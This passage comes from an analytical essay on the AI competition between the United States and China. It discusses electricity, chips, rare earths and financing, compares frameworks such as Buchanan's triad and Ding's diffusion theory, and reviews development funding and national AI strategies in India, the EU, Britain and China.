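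Regulators can therefore act cheaply by demanding larger deposits, removing projects that aren't ready, or connecting a data centre early if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power. Getting more out of existing power lines is much faster than building new ones. But these measures do little about local opposition, which blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone. A town council can turn down a data centre over electricity bills, whereas export controls don't need local approval.

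### American chips and Chinese electricity

ARI estimated in 2025 that data centres had used 184–231 TWh of electricity in the United States in 2024 and 140 TWh in China. China's total electricity consumption was about double that of the United States. ARI concluded that China might be better placed to expand in the long run, partly because its government can plan power plants, transmission lines and data centres together.

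These figures are a poor guide to AI computing power because they include ordinary servers for websites, video and banking. By the lower American estimate, China used about three quarters as much data-centre electricity as the United States but had a far smaller share of the world's AI computing power.

China's advantage is the amount of electricity it could add. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Miller (2025) cites analyses suggesting that China could have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030. That is three and a half times the average draw that the IEA expects from all the world's data centres that year. Even if the estimate is several times too high, a general shortage of electricity is unlikely to stop Chinese AI.

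However, a developer can't tell from national generation whether a particular site can get power. Large data centres in Virginia reportedly wait up to seven years for a grid connection. China has the same geographical problem, since its western provinces have abundant energy and its biggest cities are in the east. Its "East Data, West Compute" programme puts data centres in the west and links them to eastern users by fibre-optic cable. Data is much easier to move across a country than electricity, and a training run can happen almost anywhere.

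China lacks chips to put in these buildings. Congressional testimony published by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, describes a meeting of Chinese AI scientists at Tsinghua University in January 2026. There, Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, named production capacity as the main bottleneck, including the equipment and software needed to make chips. Miller reports median estimates that put China's capacity to make the most advanced chips at less than 5% of the West's in 2026 and 2027.

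Cheap electricity can make up for some of this. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 rack. Huawei's chips are worse, but its system does nearly twice as many operations per second because it links 384 of them, where Nvidia's rack has 72. The system also uses much more power, which is acceptable in a country with electricity to spare, but China has to make more than five times as many chips for less than twice the speed.

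Construction is cheaper in China too, at about $2.4 billion for a 400-megawatt site compared with $4 billion in the United States. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would cost about $4 billion less to build in China, a saving of less than a tenth of what Foxconn's site costs.

ARI's claim that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input is slightly overstated, as Huawei's system shows, but it correctly identifies what each country should fix next. The United States gains most from faster grid connections and China from more chips. American decisions about chip exports matter more because China has enough electricity to run whatever chips it could buy. The 879,000 chips that Washington had licensed by May 2026 would need only about 1.3 gigawatts if each used as much power as an H100.

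Washington cannot cut off China's electricity, so it can only expand its own supply. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan tells agencies to speed up permits and offer federal land for data centres. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he had expected better of this administration on energy, and accused it of cutting important power projects essentially because they were solar. Solar farms alone can't run a data centre through the night, but they avoid the five-year wait for gas turbines.

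### Rare earths

China has its own chokepoint further down the supply chain, in the processing of heavy rare-earth metals. These metals go into strong magnets and other specialised parts, and ARI lists computing hardware, cooling, wind turbines and advanced electric motors among their uses. China's share of this processing was 99% in 2023, larger than TSMC's share of advanced chip manufacturing.

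New data centres are likely to increase this dependence. By 2027 a single server rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Equipment that handles so much power in so little space relies on materials from a few producers, notably China. The IEA reports that trade restrictions have already affected minerals for advanced power electronics, as well as the batteries that smooth out sudden swings in demand.

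Rare earths share the traits that make chips easy to withhold. They are physical, officials can weigh them, and most of the supply passes through one country. But metals don't become obsolete, so a buyer can stockpile them for years, whereas stored chips lose much of their value. Other countries also know how to refine rare earths. They lack the plants and have been reluctant to accept the cost and pollution, but they don't have to invent anything comparable to ASML's lithography machines.

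China's leverage is therefore probably strongest in the first year or two of a cut-off, while American leverage over chips should last longer. But a large data centre takes about a year or two to build, so even a temporary cut-off could hurt badly. Officials who want to tighten chip controls have to consider how well American industry would cope if Beijing retaliated.

Some chokepoints belong to neither country. Chip factories need helium for cooling and cleaning, and no substitute matches it. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants and partly closed its shipping route. Taiwan and South Korea had been buying more than half of their helium from the Gulf.

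### Who pays?

The leading American cloud companies and their smaller rivals planned $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, 75% more than in 2025. The IEA notes that this is more than annual investment in the whole American energy sector. If the companies spent all of it on AI data centres, it would pay for about 15 gigawatts of capacity at Foxconn's price.

Big technology companies used to be able to pay for data centres from their earnings, and in 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected to run out of energy before capital. But the companies' planned spending for 2026 would use almost all the cash they generate. They borrowed about $200 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects total investment in data centres to reach $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, far more than AI companies can fund by themselves.

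The pace of construction now depends partly on what investors think of AI. Between March and October 2025, the market value of the largest cloud companies rose by about $2 trillion. It then stalled, and by early 2026 companies that mainly rent out AI chips had lost almost all their gains.

Chinese companies have announced much less spending than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. A shortage of money only partly explains the gap, because some Nvidia chips can't legally be sold to Chinese companies.

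The Chinese government has not simply made up the difference. It registered 42 clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs each in 2025, but senior officials, including President Xi Jinping, have warned against building too many data centres, and developers have cancelled many projects. These warnings make sense if a lack of good chips would have left many of the buildings half empty.

### What private money means for government

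Companies now own about 80% of large AI computing systems, up from 40% in 2019, according to Epoch AI research described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railway to come almost entirely from the private sector. For nuclear weapons and space, the government paid even where companies did the work, so it could decide what they built and for whom.

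The US federal government has limited say over AI data centres because it pays for so little of them. The $52 billion in the CHIPS Act, spread over several years, is less than one month of the spending planned for 2026. Governments can still make construction cheaper or quicker, and at least 37 American states had tax incentives for data centres by late 2025. Governments can also refuse permits and export licences, or become large customers. But outside an emergency they can't easily tell a company to build in a particular state or reserve a tenth of its chips for university research.

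Companies also build where power and capital are available, which may be abroad. Developers have proposed almost 10 gigawatts of data centres in the Middle East, and a government that relies on this capacity also depends on the countries that host it.

Private finance has still been a huge advantage for the United States, because no Congress would have voted for $715 billion in a year. But a strategy built on an American lead in compute is risky because it relies on investors continuing to want the same thing as the government. They invest for a return and could stop if it disappoints, even when officials think the lead matters most.

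### Miller's three powers and Huang's five layers

In December 2025, Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University, told senators that the key inputs to AI leadership were computing power, brain power and electrical power, a different list from Buchanan's. He judged that the United States had a commanding lead in chips, China was well ahead in electricity, and America's lead in talent was shrinking dangerously.

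His list is more useful than the triad for a legislator dividing up a budget, because each item has its own committees and remedies. He recommended faster permits and grid connections, no large-scale sales of advanced chips to China, and visas for foreign experts. But the list leaves out data. It also leaves out money, which is strange because investors' willingness to pay determines how much computing power exists. Electrical power is a much narrower problem than the name suggests, since American developers mostly struggle to get a connection at the right place within a year or two.

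In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, divides AI into energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He calls energy "the binding constraint" on how much intelligence the system can produce. His infrastructure layer covers land, power delivery, cooling, construction and networking. This separate layer is the best feature of his list because it includes the electrical transformers and grid connections that Miller's "electrical power" only implies.

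Nvidia sells the chips and much of the networking equipment, so it has a commercial interest in Huang's claim that energy is "the binding constraint" on AI. If he is right, governments should build power plants, and every extra gigawatt then needs about $30 billion of hardware, much of it from Nvidia. Huang also writes that every nation will build AI, which supports selling chips widely more than restricting them. His claim about energy is still reasonable for American data centres, many of which are waiting for power. It is hard to defend for the whole world, because memory and chip packaging are also in short supply, and in China the constraint is clearly chips.

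Huang's cake has no separate layers for data and algorithms, which presumably belong in the model layer. Its top layer, applications such as drug discovery, industrial robots and self-driving cars, has no counterpart in the triad. Huang writes that this layer is where AI creates its economic value.

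## Does a lead in the three inputs matter if others use AI better?

The triad describes how developers make a model but doesn't cover how people use it. A country could own most of the world's chips and invent the best training methods, yet gain less from AI than a rival whose factories, hospitals and armed forces make better use of ordinary models.

Buchanan has since treated use separately, dividing the AI competition with China into three contests in his interview with ChinaTalk. The first is to build the best models, which is where he thinks compute really helps. The second is to spread models around the world, especially in developing countries. The third is to adopt them for national security, and he fears that the United States could win the first contest and still fall behind by losing this one.

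His example is the tank. Britain and France invented it during the First World War but didn't work out what to do with it, and Germany used it to overrun much of Europe at the start of the Second. The example is stronger than he makes it, because the Allies had not neglected tanks. In 1940 Britain and France together had more of them than Germany, many with thicker armour, but German tanks had radios and fought in concentrated divisions with air support. However, the two sides' equipment was roughly comparable, so the example is a poor guide to a contest in which one side is a generation ahead.

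For Buchanan, adoption means getting a new commercial model into the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies soon after its release, including on classified networks, and redesigning the work around it. He wants someone to do for AI what Admiral Hyman Rickover did for nuclear power in the US Navy. He accepts that these agencies should move more slowly than a start-up because lives are at stake. But he says the best argument for a compute lead is that it "buys us time", and that a government that wastes that time gets "zero points".

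The agencies have made some use of AI. *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the report of a commission convened by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes confirmed uses in at least two American military operations, in Venezuela and Iran.

Buchanan's three contests leave out the domestic economy. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races with China and treat the economy and national security as separate ones. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-developed argument for putting adoption first, and it is also about the economy.

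### Ding's theory of great powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that general-purpose technologies shift power mainly by raising productivity. These technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses across the economy and combine well with other inventions. In his view, the country that spreads them fastest through its whole economy gains most, whether or not it invented them. Many scholars think instead that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits.

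*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, covers his historical cases. In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers who could put machines to work in many trades. In the Second, Germany had the star chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics, and scholars expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding attributes this to the wider spread of computers through the American economy, including its services.

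Ding's mechanism is the supply of ordinary engineering skill. A general technology has to be adapted to each mill, bank or warehouse, which is too much work for a few brilliant inventors. In Britain, mechanics' institutes taught the necessary skills in night lectures, and in the computer age American universities taught them in computer science degrees. This view of talent differs from one that concentrates on elite researchers. In his 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding recommended supporting community colleges and setting up centres to help small businesses adopt AI.

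Adoption is slow because users have to change how they work. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) gives the example of factories switching to electricity. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The main gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory. Buchanan compares the task facing defence agencies to this redesign.

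### How well does the theory fit China?

Ding told the senators that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He sorted the measures in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a UN ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 on measures of innovation, such as the quality of the top three universities, but 47.2 on measures of diffusion, such as links between universities and businesses. The average ranks for the United States were 11.9 and 26.9. American firms had also adopted cloud computing at more than twice the Chinese rate in 2018.

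These figures describe China before ChatGPT, and some of the testimony is now out of date. Ding repeated a claim that Chinese language models were years behind, but most estimates now put the lag at three to nine months. He also compared AI education by counting universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, 159 in the United States and 29 in China. That count measures research, which makes it a strange choice for a theory about ordinary engineers.

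In January 2026 the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* suggested nearly the opposite, that China may be years ahead in deploying AI, citing its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. China may have changed, but the two assessments also cover different things. Ding had granted that China was good at large projects in a few areas, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail. A smart port is little evidence of whether a small manufacturer inland uses AI well.

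Daniel Drezner, reviewing the book, objects that the theory works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea from patents, by counting how many different fields use a technology's vocabulary. The objection is now much weaker for AI, since people already use the same models for software, mathematics and customer service.

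Drezner's other objection is harder to answer. If the gains take decades to arrive, politicians have little reason to pay for them, and the book barely covers who loses from adoption and might resist it. Ding concedes that such thinly spread benefits are hard to lobby for, but he considers applying the theory to be policymakers' job, which is fair for a scholar but doesn't help governments much.

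David Kang, another reviewer, thinks Japan failed to catch up mainly because of its culture and politics, including a reluctance to reform its economy, though he also thinks it had too few people. China has four times the American population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its output per person was about 85% of the American level and its economy was 71% as large. Those figures can't come from the same measure, because a country with half as many people and 85% of the output per person has an economy about 43% as large. The 71% presumably reflects a very strong yen. Kang's point about size therefore still holds, and it makes Japan a less reassuring precedent for Americans thinking about China.

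Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread. This may be the most important question for Ding's theory. Unlike a steam engine, an AI agent can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records. If agents do much of this work, a broad base of engineers matters less, and adoption could take years instead of decades. But agents won't rewrite procurement law or persuade a hospital to trust them, so some of the delay would remain.

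Ding also claims less for his argument than some of his admirers do. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. In it, he assumes that technology was the driving force and examines how it helped. He likewise testified that his argument is mainly about economic growth, and that innovation may be the right way to judge countries' military power or control of supply chains.

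### What other frameworks tell a government to do

By 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had included the use of AI in its framework. Its *Final Report* describes AI as a stack of six elements: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. Applications make a model's answers useful for a particular task, and integration connects everything to the data, equipment and decisions an organisation already has. The commission ranks talent first, but warns that integration can be daunting and that people have historically underestimated it.

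Suppose an army wants AI to predict when its trucks will break down. An official who follows the triad would buy computing time, collect maintenance records and hire researchers. One who follows the commission's stack would also ask whether the depot's old software can accept the predictions, who will test them, and whether mechanics can change their schedules in response. If the software can't accept the predictions or the mechanics can't act on them, even an accurate model won't get trucks repaired before they break down.

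Scharre's fourth element, institutions, covers similar ground, and the page introducing his book calls it "maybe the most critical". He means institutions that can bring AI into the economy, society and especially the armed forces. According to *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (Siddarth, 2023), Scharre's main remedy is to make it simpler and faster for start-ups to work with the Pentagon, whose buying procedures many have failed to get through. An official following Scharre would therefore start with the contract for the truck software, because a small company may run out of money before the contract is signed.

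Institutions are much vaguer than chips. An official can count processors and set a target for them, but institutional quality has no agreed unit, and no single ministry is responsible for it. Leaving institutions out for that reason would still be a mistake, because a government would then neglect what is hard to measure even where it matters most. Siddarth instead criticizes Scharre for giving the public little say in how institutions use AI, although his case for American leadership rests on democracy.

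### How national strategies have moved

China's main AI strategy now focuses on adoption. In August 2025, China's cabinet issued its "AI+" guideline (State Council, 2025), which covers six areas, including science, industry, consumption and public administration. Transformer points out that the guideline never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, much as Ding does.

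The guideline also calls for more data, compute and talent, so China hasn't given up on the inputs. Its emphasis on use is also partly a response to a shortage. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that adoption suits China because it has a strong industrial base, plenty of industry-specific data and many mid-level engineers.

AI+ targets more than 70% penetration for "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). Intelligent terminals include phones and computers with AI built in, so China could make much of this progress as people replace their old phones.

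More specific plans have followed, including one from September 2026 to extend advanced coding tools to more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). The government has also set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies can try AI in real settings and turn what works into standards. These bases resemble the technology centres that Ding recommended to the Senate.

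The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 also made adoption a goal, with more emphasis on adoption abroad. It aims for "global dominance" through wide use of American technology, and says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards, as quoted in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*. It also tells agencies, especially the Defense Department, to buy AI faster. Of Buchanan's three contests, the plan pays more attention to the second and third than Biden's chip controls did. Ding wanted a further shift, arguing in a 2025 RAND paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, that Washington was training for a sprint to AGI when the competition would be a marathon of adoption.

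The Atlantic Council's commission took a similar position in June 2026, calling innovation and integration "equal priorities". It also proposed a national scorecard to track American progress. Its members included executives from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, all of which would profit from wider adoption. The recommendation may still be right, but these executives were unlikely to recommend slower adoption.

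### Who uses AI, and whose models do they use?

In the first half of 2026, more than 700 million people in China used generative AI, over half the population, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). The figures come from the official China Internet Network Information Center. About three quarters of these users ask chatbots questions, and 38% process text with AI. The count includes both people who used AI once and people who use it all day, so it is a weak guide to economic effects.

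China's planning agency reports that AI penetration in key industries has passed 80% (Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026)). The figure is hard to interpret because "penetration" could mean that one camera checks a factory's products for defects or that AI runs the production line. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed Ding's book, asked what counts as successful uptake and "according to whose metrics". This question is especially important when a government sets targets for penetration and then reports its own results.

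The Atlantic Council reports that between 79% and 84% of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand say AI products excite them, compared with 38% in the United States. The commission concludes that America can't compete without public trust. But its own evidence suggests that people will use AI even if they dislike it, since more than half of Americans aged 14 to 29 use it at least weekly even as they grow angrier about it. Distrust may do more damage through politics than by reducing use, for instance when a town refuses a data centre.

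Chinese models have also spread abroad. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) cites a RAND analysis in which China's share of the world market rose from about 3% to 13% after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with the largest gains in developing countries and in countries with closer ties to China. The Atlantic Council reports a steeper rise for Chinese open models, from 1.2% of global AI use at the end of 2024 to 30% during 2025, but its figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. That figure excludes people who use ChatGPT's own app and companies that buy directly from a developer, so 30% is far too high for the world as a whole.

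American companies use Chinese open models too. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

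Ding's theory and Buchanan's second contest lead to opposite conclusions about an American company that cuts its costs with a free Chinese model. In Ding's theory, power comes from using AI widely, so the United States gains, just as American factories gained from inventions made in Europe. Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. In Buchanan's second contest, power comes from others' reliance on a country's technology, so the United States loses. The chairs' narrower proposal, to keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems, would improve security while reducing adoption only a little. A general ban would reduce adoption much more unless American open models were ready to replace the Chinese ones.

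### Using AI also takes chips

Supporters of chip controls usually reply that adoption can't make up for a shortage of compute, because inference needs chips too. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that the competition depends on both innovation and diffusion, and that inference chips matter to both. It calls for tighter controls on chips like Nvidia's H20, which was legal to sell to China because it was weak at training, even though it was good at running finished models.

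A rough calculation shows when chips become a limit on use. Suppose that 700 million people each put 20,000 tokens a day through a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, that takes

700 million × 20,000 × 100 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day

Chips run well below their peak speed during inference. At 10% of peak, an H100 does about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, so the service needs roughly 160,000 of them. If one user in ten also has an agent that works through a million tokens a day, the agents need another 820,000 H100s.

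Feith estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, each worth somewhat more than two H100s. On these assumptions, the chatbots would need about a year of Huawei's production or less, and the agents would need between two and six years' worth. China has other chips, but it also needs them for training. A compute shortage would therefore do little to limit people's use of chatbots, but it would make it much harder for companies to hand whole jobs to agents.

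Inference is nonetheless easier than training for a country with poor chips. A large training run needs thousands of processors working closely together, whereas a chatbot can serve each user from a different data centre. *Ban the H20* warns that China's scattered data centres, a handicap in training, become more useful as AI shifts towards inference. The price of a given level of performance also falls quickly, so work that is too expensive to automate now may be cheap in two years, and the chip shortage limits new and demanding uses most.

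### When a frontier lead could outweigh slow adoption

A country that is slow to adopt AI could still end up ahead of its rivals if its models were good enough. Transformer describes how, after ChatGPT's release, some people in Washington came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that nobody could later overturn. On that view, a rival's better use of AI in its ports and hospitals would matter little.

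Masoud argues that the right strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how easily others can copy it. If progress is fast and copying is easy, those who use AI best win. If progress is slower and bottlenecks persist, control of compute is crucial. The case for a decisive lead depends on progress being fast and hard to copy, a combination Masoud doesn't discuss.

The short Chinese lag indicates that copying has been fairly easy so far. But if progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a wider gap in ability. On Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag, the leaders can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If progress were twice as fast, with task length doubling every 2.75 months, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 2.75)). AI's growing role in AI research makes a speed-up plausible and gives the leader more reason to keep its best model to itself.

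How widely a country must adopt AI to benefit from a lead depends on what it wants to use AI for. An intelligence agency with a much better hacking model could exploit it with a few hundred specialists and one data centre, long before the rest of the government had learned to use AI. Raising national productivity requires changes at millions of firms, most of which could do a great deal with year-old models.

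## What use is the triad to countries without advanced chips or frontier models?

Buchanan wrote about the triad for a government that could keep chips from a rival, which few other governments can do. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have some of this power because of the companies based there, but most countries are more likely to lose access to chips than to cut off anyone else. Biden's diffusion framework, for example, would have limited how many advanced chips most of the world could buy.

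Countries without advanced chips or frontier models can use the triad to list what they would have to build up, buy or borrow. Development researchers and several governments now use it this way. These countries can't use it to guide a policy of denying those resources to rivals.

### A funding plan for poorer countries

In *Financing the AI Triad*, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) turn Buchanan's three inputs into a plan for spending development money, aimed at low- and lower-middle-income countries. They wrote it for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. They note that Africa has 17% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity.

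The aim is for these countries to move from using foreign AI to adapting it, and later to helping create it. They aren't expected to train frontier models. The cost of doing so keeps rising, while the compute needed to run or adapt an existing model is falling. The sums available are small by the standards of the AI industry. Current AI, a fund launched in Paris in 2025 to pay for public datasets and open tools, started with $400 million, less than 1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

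Velasco and colleagues divide the development of each input into three stages. In the foundation stage, a country builds basic facilities that earn little or nothing. In the enhancement stage, it makes them work better. In the integration stage, it connects them and spreads them through the economy. Each stage suits different kinds of finance:

| | Foundation | Enhancement | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
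| Data | Storage, collection and security rules, paid for by government loans, development bonds and grants for technical help | Better quality, privacy and sharing, paid for by performance contracts, structured funds, impact bonds and prizes | Systems linked across sectors, paid for by public-private partnerships, commercial loans and results-based finance |
| Algorithms | Research and teaching, paid for by grants and equity investment | Prototypes for local problems, paid for by prizes, impact bonds and mezzanine finance (a mix of debt and equity) | Commercial products, paid for by venture capital, structured funds and commercial loans |
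| Compute | Buildings, electricity and technical skills, paid for by government loans, loans shared among several lenders, and grants | Greater efficiency and capacity, paid for by structured funds, performance-based finance and green bonds | Advanced or specialised facilities, paid for by public-private partnerships, specialised funds and results-based finance |

The reasoning is that private investors want evidence of future income, which a new research laboratory or records system can't provide, so governments and donors pay first. Once a project has clear targets, they can share the risk with private investors, for example through an impact bond. Investors in the bond pay at the start and get their money back only if the project succeeds. Commercial lenders come in when the project has paying customers.

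Rwanda's national data centre is the paper's example of the first cell, the foundation stage for data. A government that wants to use its records for AI needs somewhere secure to keep them, but few customers would pay for such storage at first. Rwanda relied heavily on cheap loans and technical help for its basic digital systems, including support from a World Bank project that the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank co-financed, but built the data centre through a joint venture with Korea Telecom.

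The example fits the grid only loosely. The joint venture brought in a foreign company at a stage when, according to the grid, there should be little commercial interest. A data centre also supplies compute, so it could go in two rows. The grid is more useful for checking whether the finance suits a project than for classifying projects. For instance, a loan that a ministry must repay from data-centre fees within three years would probably be a mistake for any project in the first column.

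Compute depends on electricity, which the triad leaves out. Many of these countries lack a reliable supply, so Velasco and colleagues recommend building one before data centres, or together with them. Small solar-powered data centres could serve hospitals and schools in the meantime.

### What vaccine and climate funds can teach

Velasco and colleagues compared nine existing funds to work out how a fund for AI should run. Gavi buys vaccines for poorer countries, the Global Fund fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the Global Financing Facility pays for the health of mothers and children. The Green Climate Fund, the Global Environment Facility and the Adaptation Fund deal with climate and the environment. The other three are the UN Technology Bank, the Global Infrastructure Facility and a fund for South Africa's energy transition. The researchers chose dissimilar funds because a feature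 that helps in very different fields might help in AI too.

The paper found that good funds share control among donors, recipients and independent experts, let recipient countries set the priorities, provide predictable funding, measure results, and guard against fraud and conflicts of interest. For AI, it suggests that no contributor should hold more than 20% of the votes and that funders should commit money for three to five years at a time.

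It also describes two ways funds can fail. Companies can gain too much influence, as when drug makers with seats on Gavi's board hid price information. This could easily happen to an AI fund with Nvidia or Microsoft on its board, so the paper proposes limiting any one vendor to 25% of compute purchases. A fund can also depend on too few donors, who then impose their own priorities. In Liberia, the Global Fund's donors chose measures that displaced local health targets.

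The comparison is weak evidence that these features cause success. The paper's annex records donor dominance and alleged conflicts of interest at the Global Fund, yet AIDS deaths in the countries it supports fell by 73% between 2002 and 2023. The UN Technology Bank is credited with balanced representation but has only about $40 million a year, while the Global Fund has had $55 billion in total. Size explains the difference in their results at least as well as design does, though Velasco and colleagues suggest that design may matter more.

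They then propose a four-step process. Suppose a country wants AI to help rural nurses decide which patients to refer to a hospital:

1. A national team writes an investment case covering all three inputs. It might include digitising clinic records, paying a university to adapt an open model to local languages, and renting computing time, each with a budget and a way to measure progress.
2. A board and an independent scientific council check the case for technical quality, ethical problems and undue influence by suppliers.
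3. The fund pays for the first 12 months, during which the team also records its starting point, such as how many clinics have usable records.
4. At month 12, reviewers look at the results, change the plan if necessary and release the next payment.

A year is a reasonable first review period for digitising records, but it is too short for a data centre, which may still lack a grid connection by then.

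Velasco and colleagues call their proposal a preliminary design based on analogy and say that nobody has systematically studied which kinds of finance build AI capacity in poor countries. They also leave human capital for separate analysis, but it is hard to separate in practice. They label the algorithms column of their own safeguards table as talent, research and scaling, and reserve 10% of dataset budgets for skills. The omission matters most where trained people emigrate, because a country may still be repaying a loan for a research programme long after its best graduates have left.

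They also acknowledge that AI competes with health and schooling for money, and that waiting may be cheaper because the technology's cost keeps falling. Waiting makes more sense for chips than for power lines or well-kept medical records. Chips lose value within a few years, so a country without an urgent use for them should rent rather than buy. Power lines and medical records hold their value much longer and are useful even if the AI project fails.

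### Where India, the European Union and Britain put their money

India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about $1.25 billion over five years. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to a question in parliament, breaks the budget down (a crore is ten million rupees):

| Part of the mission | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
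| Compute | 4,563 | 44% |
| Innovation centre, to build Indian models | 1,971 | 19% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | 19% |
| Skills | 883 | 9% |
| Applications | 689 | 7% |
| Datasets | 200 | 2% |
| Overheads | 103 | 1% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

The mission spends 65% of its money on the parts that correspond to the triad, which are compute, datasets and the innovation centre. It also funds skills, applications, start-up finance and safety. Compute gets 23 times as much as data, partly because the datasets platform mainly prepares records that public bodies already hold, which costs far less than buying chips. Even so, 2% for data looks low for a country with many languages in which the leading models had little text to train on.

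India's compute programme had grown from an original target of 10,000 GPUs to 38,000 by October 2025, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Users pay a subsidised 65 rupees, less than a dollar, per GPU-hour (Press Information Bureau, December 2025). If all of these chips were H100s working together at 40% of peak speed, they could repeat the training of China's Kimi K2 Thinking in about three days, or of Grok 4 in a little over a year. In practice, many users share the chips, and these estimates exclude the experiments that come before a final training run. Still, the calculation suggests that an Indian developer trying to match an efficient Chinese model may be held back more by a lack of experienced researchers and good training data than by the number of chips in the country.

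The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) has five parts. The first three are computing infrastructure, data, and algorithms combined with adoption, and the other two are skills and help with complying with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Here too, most of the money goes to compute. Supercomputers and the "AI Factories" that give researchers and start-ups access to them account for €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. The Commission also hopes to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. It has set aside close to €700 million for generative AI research and applications, but the plan gives no comparable figure for data.

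The gigafactory target looks optimistic. At Foxconn's price for a site with Nvidia's newest chips, 100,000 of them would cost about $18 billion, so €20 billion would pay for little more than one gigafactory unless private partners added several times as much. Older chips are cheaper but do less work, which makes the number of chips a poor target. Permits are another obstacle. The Commission says they often take more than four years for a European data centre, twice as long as the fastest builders need for a whole site.

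Algorithms have since become less prominent in the Commission's descriptions. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan Q&A* lists the ingredients of an AI Factory as "computer power, data, and talent", much as Scharre put people in place of algorithms. PubAffairs Bruxelles' April 2026 progress report, *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, lists the plan's five pillars as infrastructure, data, talent, adoption and trustworthy AI. By then the EU had 19 AI Factories and €1 billion of funding calls for adoption, but the gigafactories were still to come.

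Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is similar. It covers computing infrastructure, data, talent and regulation, with a separate part on adoption but no separate heading for algorithms. This structure makes sense for governments that can use published methods but have to pay for machines and train people.

### China's five-year plan

Chinese planners use all three of Buchanan's inputs. Chapter 12 of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) is about strengthening the efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and has one section on each. Chapter 13 covers the AI+ initiative and Chapter 14 covers governance. Talent appears earlier, alongside education and science. The wording is not evidence that Beijing borrowed from Buchanan, since computer scientists had used the same division long before 2020.

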